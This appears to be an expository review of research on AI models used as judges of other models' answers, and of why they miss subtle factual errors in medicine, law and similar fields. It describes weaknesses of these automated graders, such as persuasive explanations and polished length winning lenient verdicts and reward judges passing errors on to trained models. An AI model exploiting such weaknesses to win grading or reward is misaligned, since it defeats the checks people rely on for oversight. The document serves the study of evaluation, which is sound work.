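# Missing domain knowledge as a cause of AI judges' errors on subtle factual mistakes

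## How model judges grade answers and what counts as a miss

A model judge is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to grade or compare answers, usually ones written by other language models. Companies and researchers use model judges because there is far more text to grade than people can read. In specialised fields such as medicine, law and finance, though, model judges accept factual mistakes that a professional would catch. The two main explanations are that the judge lacks the fact that would expose the mistake, or that it has the fact but still gives a good grade because the answer is long, detailed and well written. Giving the judge more knowledge of the field will not fix the second problem.

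### What the judge sees and what it returns

In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the practice broadly as using language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Usually, the developer prompts the model with a question, the answer to grade and some instructions, and the model returns a score, a label or a choice, sometimes with its reasons.

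The developer can also include a reference answer as the standard to grade against, such as a physician's own reply to the same patient. Without one, the judge often has only its training to go on. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) write in *LLMs-as-Judges* that the main drawback of grading without references is that it works poorly in domains where the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

Model judges usually grade answers in one of two formats. In single, or pointwise, grading, the judge sees one answer and returns a score, say from 1 to 5, or a yes or no. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Some pairwise prompts allow a tie, and some distinguish "both good" from "both bad". Without a "both bad" option, the judge can't record a mistake that both answers share. A pairwise verdict is also harder to interpret, because a judge may detect an error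 in an answer and still pick that answer for other reasons.

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) treat pass-or-fail grading as a separate format. The judge answers a yes-or-no question about a defined violation, such as "Does the section contain an error?" A wrong verdict either lets harmful text through or raises a false alarm.

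Scoring answers separately and comparing them in pairs can give conflicting results. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, then prefer B when it sees them together. *JudgmentBench* (2026) measured the rank correlation between human graders and GPT-5.4 on the same work, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.200 when the graders scored against a rubric (a list of criteria) and 0.375 when they compared answers directly. But pairwise verdicts can depend on the order in which the answers appear. Pakull and colleagues had six models judge pairs of German hospital discharge summaries, and between 17% and 34% of the verdicts flipped when the two summaries swapped places. Swapping them changes no facts, so something other than knowledge decided those verdicts.

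A judge's accuracy also depends heavily on what the developer puts in the prompt. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the work of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, as it handled patient records. Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs. They could not tell faulty runs from correct ones when the fault left the answer unchanged, and scored about zero on the study's measure of discrimination. Judges that saw the full run, including the record system's responses, scored 0.75. For misreported clinical values, those responses alone added 0.64, because without them the judge had nothing to compare the value with. The judges given only the final answer lacked information about the patient rather than domain knowledge, since medical training can't supply an individual patient's test result.

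### What the verdicts are for, and why experts do not give them all

Model judges are used most visibly in benchmarks, the standard tests that rank models. MedHELM, a large medical benchmark, ranks models on judge scores. Judges also work as filters. In one experiment in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, a model made four attempts at each task and a GPT-5 judge chose the best. *PersonalPlan* (2026), a system for teaching programming, uses a judge to filter its training data.

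The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a judge that scores research reports against rubrics and supplies the main reward. Using large models would have taken dozens of calls per report and cost too much, so the developers trained a cheaper judge on a strong model's scores. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a judge trained to match the median score of several leading models. The median reduces the noise from any one model, but it doesn't correct for an error that most of them miss. The trained judge then learns to miss that error too, and its reward encourages the model trained on its scores to repeat it.

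Experts could in principle do all this grading, but it would take too much time and money, especially for a training run that needs a new verdict on every answer. Each expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour on average, so Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a judge that took 22 seconds to evaluate a clinical summary, while physicians took around 10 minutes. The underlying study, *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, used the median score of seven human reviewers as its standard, so each summary required more than an hour of reviewing in total.

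### Subtle factual errors

A subtle factual error is a false statement in an otherwise fluent and plausible answer, which a reader can detect only by knowing the relevant fact or looking it up. Suppose a patient with a mechanical heart valve is tired of the regular blood tests that warfarin, a blood thinner, requires. In a clear and sympathetic answer, a chatbot suggests asking the doctor about dabigatran, a newer drug that it correctly says needs no routine tests of that kind. But dabigatran is contraindicated in people with mechanical heart valves, which a cardiologist would notice and most other readers would miss.

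If an answer tells the patient to take one tablet twice a day and then gives the daily total as three tablets, any careful reader can see the contradiction from the text alone. A judge that passes this error has read or reasoned badly. Of the two errors, only the dabigatran one might be missed because the judge lacked a fact.

A miss occurs when the judge passes or prefers an answer containing an error that experts have confirmed. Errors need to be confirmed because experts overlook things too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) found that individual annotators of medical answers were likely to miss factual errors that an adjudicator later validated. In the same study, medical experts reviewed 124 sections from another medical dataset where a model judge had disagreed with the original labels, and they found that some of the judge's objections were correct. Labels from a single annotator can therefore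 make a judge look worse than it is, and can also hide errors that both the judge and the annotator missed.

The opposite mistake is a false alarm, in which the judge marks a correct answer as wrong. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a judge rejected a statement about antibiotics and acute rhinosinusitis because the source text discussed closely related conditions under other names, such as acute purulent rhinitis. Medical experts recognised the match and accepted the statement. Weak medical knowledge, or a failure to apply it, can therefore cause false alarms as well as misses.

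### Why raw agreement hides misses

The simplest way to check a judge is raw agreement, the share of answers on which its verdict matches the experts'. It works badly when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 answers contain an error, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with the experts 95% of the time but misses all five errors.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

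Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the automated grader passed 69.1% of the criteria and the human raters passed 69.9%. By chance, both would pass a criterion about 48% of the time and both would fail it about 9% of the time, so chance agreement is 57.6%. The reported kappa of 0.911 then corresponds to raw agreement of about 96%. For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its raw agreement, so kappa is 0.

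Two other rates measure misses and false alarms directly. The detection rate is the share of answers with confirmed errors that the judge catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The detection rate often appears as "recall" or "sensitivity", but some authors use sensitivity for the judge's success on correct answers, so it pays to check. Here are three invented judges on the same 100 answers:

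| Judge | Errors caught (of 5) | Correct answers rejected (of 95) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Lenient | 2 | 1 | 96% | 0.48 | 40% | 1% |
| Strict | 4 | 6 | 93% | 0.50 | 80% | 6% |

The strict judge has the lowest raw agreement, below that of a judge that passes every answer. Kappa reveals the failure of the judge that passes everything, but it is nearly the same for the lenient and strict judges, even though the strict one catches twice as many errors.

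Real judges show the same pattern. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of which contained a violation. The first judge was right on 90% of the items and caught 57% of the violations. The second was right on 85% and caught 76%, but raised 133 false alarms compared with the first judge's 69. Kappa calculated from these counts is 0.42 for the first judge and 0.38 for the second, so here too it ranks the judges in the wrong order for anyone mainly worried about misses. When one verdict is much more common than the other, kappa can also fall towards zero even though two raters agree on the hard cases. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti in 1990.

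In Pakull and colleagues' audit, model judges looked for errors in 710 sections of letters to cancer patients, with two oncologists' annotations as the standard. Detection rates for major and critical errors ranged from 13% to 90%. The audit measured agreement with a statistic related to kappa that is more reliable when labels are rare. Even on this measure, the judge with the highest detection rate had the lowest score, 0.517 against a median of about 0.84, because it raised so many false alarms.

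High agreement figures need the same caution even when the task doesn't involve rare errors. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026, *Reliability without Validity*) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a widely used set of pairwise comparisons with human verdicts, and found that "85% agreement" corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap arises because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that the human raters called a tie.

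Misses also distort the scores judges produce. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this judge, a model that is right half the time scores 60% (0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50%), and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The judge shrinks the true 40-point difference between the models to 24 points. Collot and colleagues show that the true difference is always multiplied by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate (Youden's J), which here is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.

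If both rates are known, the true score can be calculated from the judge's score. Lee and colleagues estimate the rates from a sample that people have labelled, and in one of their cases about 200 labels narrow the uncertainty interval to less than 10 points wide. But the correction fixes only the average. It doesn't identify which passed answers contain errors, so it does little for a developer who is filtering data or rewarding single answers. For comparisons between models, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge's rates are the same for every model it grades. If one model's mistakes are subtler than another's, the judge will catch a smaller share of them, and that model will look better than it is.

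### A missing fact or something else

A detection rate measures how often a judge catches errors, but not why it misses them. A judge that passes the dabigatran answer may lack the contraindication. Or it may be able to state the contraindication when asked, yet pass the answer because it reads like good advice or because the prompt asked about helpfulness and not safety. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found that its judges agreed more with lay raters than with experts, and suggested that surface features may be responsible, though it called this idea speculative. Whatever the cause, we see only that an expert caught the error and the judge passed it, which doesn't show whether the judge lacked the fact or something else decided the verdict.

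## Judges that agree with lay raters more than with experts

If a judge misses errors that only a professional can see, its verdicts should resemble a lay rater's more than an expert's. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, found this pattern in dietetics and mental health. For each field, they took 25 instructions a user might give a chatbot and asked ten experts and ten lay raters which of two answers they preferred. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with a plain prompt and with an expert persona, a prompt that told it to judge as a professional in the field.

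| Agreement on overall preference | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with expert persona and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay raters | 80% | 80% |

Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is weak. The expert persona raised agreement by only four points. A persona adds no facts about nutrition or therapy, so it can help only if the judge already has the relevant knowledge and isn't using it.

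Overall preference mixes many considerations, so the raters also answered narrower questions, including one about accuracy. If missing facts caused most of the disagreement, GPT-4 and the experts should have agreed least on this question. In dietetics they agreed on accuracy 56% of the time, which is consistent with that explanation. In mental health they agreed on accuracy 80% of the time, twenty points more than on overall preference, so much of their disagreement about which answer was better must have had other causes. But these figures may rest on as few as nine or ten questions per field (5 of 9 is 56%, and 8 of 10 is 80%). With so few questions, changing two verdicts in dietetics could almost eliminate the difference between the fields.

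The experts' written explanations don't settle the matter either. Some experts objected to the facts in an answer, and others preferred the shorter answer. Suppose a client with advanced kidney disease asks for snack ideas. A dietitian might reject the longer answer because it recommends bananas and dried apricots, which are high in potassium. Or the longer answer might be correct, and the dietitian might reject it because nobody needs a list of fifteen snacks. In both cases, the preference data would show the expert picking the shorter answer and GPT-4 and the lay raters picking the longer one, but only in the potassium case would GPT-4 have missed a factual error. GPT-4 explained its choices too, but the reason a model gives for a verdict may not be what determined it.

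### How much 25 instructions can show

GPT-4's agreement percentages for overall preference are all multiples of four, as we would expect if Szymanski and colleagues compared one GPT-4 verdict with one group verdict on each of 25 instructions. If so, GPT-4 agreed with the lay raters on 20 instructions in each field, and with the experts on 16 in dietetics and 15 in mental health. The difference between lay raters and experts would then be four instructions in dietetics and five in mental health, and the expert persona would have added agreement on one instruction in each field.

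Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference (p < 0.0001 on a chi-squared test), but they don't state whether the test counted instructions or individual ratings. Counting instructions gives 25 verdicts per group and, for 80% against 64%, a p-value of about 0.21, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. If all ten raters judged every instruction, there would be 250 ratings per group, and the p-value would fall to about 0.00007. Only the larger count fits the reported value. But ten people's ratings of the same two answers are not independent, because they all depend on that one pair. A test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty that the gap would recur with 25 new instructions.

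The evidence that GPT-4 falls short of the experts' own standard is stronger. Two experts who each independently pick the better answer 85% of the time will agree on about 75% of pairs (0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745), which is the figure for dietetics. A judge as good as one of those experts should match the panel's majority about 85% of the time, or on 21 of the 25 instructions. GPT-4 apparently matched it on 16, and a judge that good would match it on 16 or fewer less than 1% of the time. This assumes that every pair contains a better answer. Where the two answers are about equally good, the majority is partly luck, and even an expert would match it less often.

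So GPT-4 probably judged differently from the experts, but we can't tell why from preferences alone. Knowing which facts GPT-4 was given helps.

### A judge with the answer key

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on an assigned case. The official exam committee marked the drafts out of 100, with 50 as the pass mark. GPT-4o then marked the same drafts, using criteria taken from the committee's documents.

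| Draft written by | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik (a Polish open model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee and GPT-4o mostly agreed on language and style, where their marks out of 10 differed by a single point on two of the three drafts. Nearly all of the gap between them comes from the marks for law, facts and reasoning. GPT-4o also marked Bielik's draft only slightly below the other two, although it was far worse.

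A lack of knowledge about Polish procurement law can't explain GPT-4o's lenient score, because its prompt contained the correct answers to the case, complete with article numbers. The case depended largely on whether the buyer should have asked a bidder to complete its documents before rejecting its offer. According to the answer key, Article 107(2) required the buyer to ask. Bielik's draft relied instead on Article 107(3), which it interpreted as forbidding any additions. GPT-4o identified this error, but called it a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points, leaving the draft with nearly full marks for legal provisions.

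Something similar happened with GPT-4.1's draft, which named a panel of several members in a case that called for a single member. The key covered the size of the panel, but GPT-4o didn't mention it in its comments on the draft and instead criticized missing section labels and long sentences.

Missing knowledge may still explain some of what GPT-4o let through. The committee found that Claude 4 Sonnet's draft cited articles that don't exist, while GPT-4o described the draft's provisions as "correctly referenced". The key listed only the articles that mattered to the case, so to catch an invented one, GPT-4o would have had to know the statute well, or at least flag any article the key left out. Karp and colleagues tested the three candidate models on multiple-choice questions about procurement law, and the best scored 72% on the 2025 questions without reference material. They didn't give GPT-4o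 the same test, which would have shown how much of the law the judge knew.

These results all come from three drafts on one case, and the committee knew that models had written them. That may have made it stricter, although its members maintained that the drafts were so much worse than the human candidates' work that knowing the source made no difference. Strictness alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 51 to 77 points. Karp and colleagues report that at first glance the drafts looked like legally valid judgments even to the committee, and that the faults became clear on closer reading. Experts who grade in a hurry might therefore reach verdicts much like GPT-4o's.

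### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can also reach the same verdict as an expert without noticing what the expert noticed. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' explanations with clinicians' notes on chatbot answers to medical questions. The judges had to identify answers that left out something a patient needs to know to stay safe. These are omissions rather than false statements, but the difficulty is similar, since a reader who doesn't know what an answer should include can't tell what is missing.

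The three judges were Llama 3.3 70B, the biomedical model OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini, each tested with several scoring schemes. DeLucia and colleagues measured how well the scores separated complete from incomplete answers using AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The judges' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one scheme whose results were circular.

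Even when the judge reached the same verdict as the clinician, its reasons often differed. When both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2%, and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge instead cited missing guidance on when to stop exercising and which conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, rule out heavy lifting. This case counts towards the agreement rate, although the judge missed the danger the clinician identified. A developer who revised the answer using the judge's comments would still leave out the warning.

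In 50% to 81% of false alarms, depending on the scoring scheme, the judge objected that the answer left out something the clinician considered non-essential. Some of the experts in Szymanski and colleagues' study liked short answers, so both studies may reflect the same difference in taste.

In 49% to 77% of the misses, the judge's explanation showed no awareness of the omission that the clinician had found. This could reflect missing knowledge, but in some cases the judge may not have looked for omissions. When DeLucia and colleagues added clinician-graded examples to the prompt for the simplest scoring scheme and told the judge to search for missing information, the share of misses with no sign of awareness fell from 77.0% to 49.9%. The share in which the judge noticed the omission but rated it less dangerous than the clinician did rose by 27.3 points. The new prompt led the judges to flag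 more answers, both complete and incomplete, but didn't make them better at telling the two apart.

The exact percentages depend on judgments made by other models. GPT-5 Mini, itself one of the judges, decided whether two explanations matched, guided by examples that two of the researchers had labelled. In the larger of the two datasets, GPT-4.1 produced the "clinician" verdicts by checking answers against criteria that clinicians had written.

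### Where judges come close to experts

Some judges agree with experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked models to find formulas that describe scientific data in 118 problems from six disciplines. One model judge checked whether each formula was scientifically valid, another compared it with a hidden law that had generated the data, and a third decided whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. Five domain experts labelled 135 items for each task. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the experts' majority label was 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77 for the three tasks, all within the range between pairs of human raters.

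These are technical subjects, and the judges were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4.1, neither of them the strongest model of its time. The task was easier because the judges needed to supply little of the science themselves. To assess validity, the judge worked through a list of requirements that the researchers had drawn from published papers and that people had checked, and it could run code to see whether a formula met them. To assess structure, it compared the formula with the hidden law. With the right checklist, a judge can catch a formula that fits nuclear physics data very well but contains a resonance peak that doesn't exist, even without expert knowledge of nuclear physics.

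GPT-4o also had an answer key in the Polish exam, but its marks were far from the committee's. One difference is that it had to combine all its findings into a single mark out of 30 for legal provisions, so it could identify a decisive error and still deduct only two points. The validity judge in Huang and colleagues' study gave a separate verdict on each requirement, which leaves less room to give an error too little weight. The grader in MKA, which agreed closely with human raters, also judges one criterion at a time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate verdicts, because GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-4o and Huang and colleagues let it reason at length.

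In open-ended comparisons, a model judge's agreement with experts can also come close to the experts' agreement with each other, partly because the experts agree less. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In dietetics, the figures were 64% for GPT-4 and 75% for the experts. The two judges are only two points apart, and because the dietetics comparison used 25 instructions, the 95% confidence interval around its 64% runs from about 45% to 80%. Readers could still draw opposite conclusions about model judges from the two studies, because GDPval's grader falls 5 points short of the experts' own agreement and GPT-4 falls 11 points short.

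Agreement between judges and experts can also vary widely within one field. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) had three experts with psychiatric training and four model judges rate ten replies to each of 1,000 messages from people seeking support. They averaged the ratings for each of the nine models that had written replies, then used the intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency, to measure how similarly judges and experts ranked those models. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.95 for guidance and informativeness, but between 0.26 and 0.73 for safety and relevance.

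Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may require expertise that the judges lack. That would fit a knowledge gap, since spotting unsafe advice takes more training than spotting helpful advice. But the experts' average safety ratings for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, while their guidance ratings ran from 3.07 to 4.51. When the models barely differ, small disagreements can change their ranking and lower the correlation, even if the judge's individual scores are close to the experts'. For safety they were fairly close, with a mean squared error between 0.45 and 0.55, compared with 0.92 to 1.51 for guidance.

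The high correlations also don't show how well a judge assesses any single conversation, because they are based on averages over 1,000 conversations. A judge could miss every subtle error and still rank the models correctly if the models with the most errors also gave the vaguest guidance.

### Why a judge might share lay raters' tastes

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that judges resemble lay raters because of how developers train them. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually refine it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. People without training in a subject can't penalise subtle factual errors they don't notice, so they choose by qualities they can assess, such as clarity, tone and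 detail. A model trained on their choices may learn to favour the same qualities, and may then favour them when it grades.

On this account, the judge may know that dabigatran is wrong for the patient with the heart valve, but have learned from lay preferences to give a warm, thorough answer a high score. Missing knowledge is then not the main problem. The 80% agreement with lay raters and the similar result from Bavaresco and colleagues fit this account. So does GPT-4o's behaviour in the Polish exam, where it came close to the committee's marks for language and hardly penalised an error that it had found.

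Shared ignorance would also produce high agreement with lay raters. If neither GPT-4 nor the lay raters know that dried apricots are a problem in kidney disease, both will see two answers with no apparent errors and may pick the more detailed one, even if GPT-4 was never trained on lay preferences. The small effect of the expert persona slightly favours ignorance as the explanation, since a judge that knew the facts but applied a lay standard might have changed more of its verdicts when told to judge as a professional. But a line in a prompt may be too weak to override a preference learned in training.

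Models could also pick up lay judgment from their training text, before any preference training. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) repeated three published experiments on how ordinary people make legal judgments, with language models as participants. Each of the nearly 10,000 simulated decisions came from a separate session, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The models rated hidden contract fees as more enforceable than fair, and their judgments were closer to those of ordinary consumers than to those of legal professionals. When they assessed negligence, they gave more weight to how common the behavior was than to its costs and benefits, whereas legal textbooks do the opposite.

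Arbel points out that a model can recite the textbook formula for negligence, so in this case at least, judging like a layperson doesn't imply ignorance of the expert rule. He attributes the pattern to training on human discourse, where lay thinking is pervasive, rather than to preference training. His experiments differ from grading, however, because legal standards often depend on what a reasonable person would think, so a lay answer may be the right one. An AI judge that accepts a wrong drug recommendation is making an error, even if a layperson would accept it too.

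These explanations make different predictions. If preference training is responsible, a judge should agree with lay raters more after that training than before it, even on answers whose errors it can identify when asked directly. If the cause is training on ordinary text, the judge should already resemble lay raters before preference training. If the judge simply lacks the facts, supplying them should move its verdicts towards the experts', whatever its training history.

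## What a knowledge gap is and how to tell it from other causes

A judge has a knowledge gap if it misses an error that it would catch if given the relevant fact. Suppose a judge passes an answer that wrongly recommends dabigatran to a patient with a mechanical heart valve. To test for a knowledge gap, a researcher adds a sentence to the prompt saying that people with mechanical heart valves must not take dabigatran, and changes nothing else. If the judge now fails the answer, the missing fact explains the miss; otherwise, we have to look for another cause.

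*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. A judgment error occurs when a judge misjudges quality because its knowledge or reasoning is limited. A judgment bias occurs when something irrelevant, such as length or tone, changes the verdict while the quality stays the same. The paper criticizes earlier benchmarks for counting plain errors as bias, such as when a judge accepts that the square root of 36 is 7. But its category of judgment error is too broad here. A judge that never learned the contraindication and a judge that fails to connect it with this patient's valve both make a judgment error, but a drug reference would help only the first.

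### Other causes of a miss

A judge may know a fact and not apply it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it when shown the text that precedes it on the original page. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but the strongest models failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first. Models may encode a smaller share of facts from specialised fields than from Wikipedia, but a judge could still have a contraindication stored and fail to recall it while grading an answer about blood tests.

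Judges can also misapply a rule they have been given. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) gave five older models questions on US civil procedure together with all the rules they needed. In one case, Marla moves from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and has no clear plans for afterwards. Many models concluded that her legal home was still Montana because the course was short, although her open-ended plans made it Denver.

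A false belief is different from a missing fact. Suppose the judge believes that dabigatran can replace warfarin in any patient. It will pass the faulty answer, but it will also reject correct answers that warn against the drug, and these false alarms can reveal the belief. Supplying the fact works only if the judge follows the prompt over what it learned in training. Experiments with reference answers and sources have tested whether judges do this. When the judge does follow the prompt, the counterfactual test can't distinguish a false belief from a gap, so the researcher has to ask the judge about the drug beforehand.

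Sometimes the judge detects the error but gives it little weight, as GPT-4o did when it took two points off a Polish judgment that relied on the wrong paragraph. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found many disputes of this kind in mathematics. Its AI judges graded 224 exam solutions by high-school students, using a reference answer and a marking scheme for each step. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the experts' by at least two points on 64 solutions. A second human grader, who marked a sample of 50, never differed by that much. In 26 of the 64 cases the dispute was about how serious an error was, often because the judge gave partial credit that the marking scheme didn't allow. In another 20, the experts penalised gaps in the logic more heavily than the judge did. Because the prompt included the correct solution, ignorance of high-school mathematics is unlikely to explain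 most of these disputes.

Finally, the fact may exist only in a document that the judge never saw. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that said its sources gave no cost for adding a second floor to a house, although one of them gave a price per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer passed it three times, then flagged it when shown the sources. This case passes the counterfactual test, but, as with the judges that weren't shown the patient records, the missing information wasn't domain knowledge. The definition must therefore cover only facts that a professional would know or could find in a standard reference.

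### Noticing an error and acting on it

Let d be the chance that the judge notices an error, and w the chance that an error it has noticed decides the verdict. A miss happens either when the judge doesn't notice the error, or when it notices and something else decides:

P(miss) = (1 − d) + d(1 − w)

This simplifies to 1 − dw. A judge that notices 90% of errors but acts on only half of those misses 55%, as does one that notices half and acts on 90% of those. More facts might help the second judge considerably, but the first needs stricter grading instructions. Missing facts, false beliefs, failures of recall and missing documents all lower d, while leniency and a preference for polished writing mainly lower w.

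*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached to the same answer. Adding a plain explanation lowered the share of wrong answers that the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of correct answers that they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. On average, the judges distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as before, but accepted more of both. This looks more like a fall in w than in d.

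Cai and colleagues also used 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93.2% of the time on their own. The judges rejected 84% of the wrong answers to these questions, but only 77% when a persuasive explanation came with them. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 correctly, and its rejection rate still fell by 6.2 points. These questions depend on reading an image rather than on professional knowledge, but the results show that a judge can accept a wrong answer even when it can work out the right one.

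### A worked example

Suppose a judge compares 200 pairs of answers about drug safety, and exactly one answer in each pair contains a confirmed error. The judge prefers the faulty answer in 90 pairs, and in 40 of those it names the error in its explanation.

For the other 50, the researcher starts again with a neutral prompt, which asks the judge to recheck the passage containing the error but adds no information. This fixes 10 verdicts. The researcher then repeats the request with the relevant fact included, which fixes 25 more. The last 15 stay wrong.

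| What happened | Misses | Share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge named the error but preferred the faulty answer | 40 | 44% |
| Neutral prompt fixed the verdict | 10 | 11% |
| Only the supplied fact fixed the verdict | 25 | 28% |
| Verdict stayed wrong even with the fact | 15 | 17% |

If the judge also named the error in all 110 pairs it got right, it noticed 150 of the 200 errors, so d is 0.75. It acted on 110 of those 150, so w is about 0.73. The formula then gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or about 45%, which matches the 90 misses out of 200.

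Knowledge gaps account for an estimated 25 misses, or 28%. Blaming missing knowledge for every error the judge failed to name would give an estimate of 50, or 56%. Supplying the facts without first trying the neutral prompt would give 35, or 39%. Even with every relevant fact in its prompt, the judge would still get 55 pairs wrong. It had already found the error in 40 of them. In the other 15, it may have rejected the fact, misapplied it as Mishra and colleagues' models misapplied legal rules, or accepted it but preferred the faulty answer for other reasons.

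### Why the neutral prompt is needed

Some verdicts change when the same prompt is run again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. The outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs ten times each. Its verdicts varied on 20% of the pairs, with an average flip rate of 6.4%.

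This noise is especially misleading when a researcher retests only misses. All 50 verdicts in the second stage of the example are wrong, and there are only two options, so any random change makes a verdict correct. If five verdicts improve after the researcher supplies facts, the same five might have improved without them.

A request to recheck also signals to the judge that something may be wrong. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as detecting unsafe or toxic text. Verdicts changed 2% to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated the question or made changes that carried no information. A single expression of mild doubt flipped 14% of yes-or-no verdicts. At that rate, doubt alone would flip seven of the 50 misses to the correct verdict. The study used deliberately difficult cases, so verdicts on ordinary cases may flip less often.

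When the researchers knew the right answer, 56% to 63% of the flips under scripted pressure moved away from the right answer. The same prompts must therefore also be tried on pairs that the judge got right. If asking for a recheck also overturns many of the 110 correct verdicts, the request has only made the judge less certain. The supplied fact needs a similar check, because any mention of dabigatran draws attention to it. A true but irrelevant statement, such as that patients should swallow the capsules whole, shouldn't change the verdict.

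The neutral prompt can also recover knowledge that the judge has but didn't use. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each general-knowledge question six times. They treated an answer as missing if the model never produced it, and as known if it produced it every time. They then altered the prompts so the models made mistakes on some questions they could answer. A general instruction to be factual and precise fixed 9% to 51% of these mistakes, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors on questions where the answer was missing.

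So the 10 verdicts that the neutral prompt fixes are poor evidence of missing knowledge. The 25 that need the fact may still include some where the judge had the fact stored but couldn't retrieve it. Asking the judge directly in a separate session whether people with mechanical heart valves can take dabigatran would identify some of those. The distinction matters less to a developer who can put the fact in the prompt than to one deciding whether to train the model on more pharmacology.

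### Why the judge's stated reason must be scored

The worked example depends on knowing when the judge noticed an error, and we can't tell that from a verdict. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had four models check whether answers cited documents that were still in force. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. For each, an incorrect answer cited the old standard after it had been replaced. Matched correct answers cited the new standard, the old standard at a date when it was still in force, or a different standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

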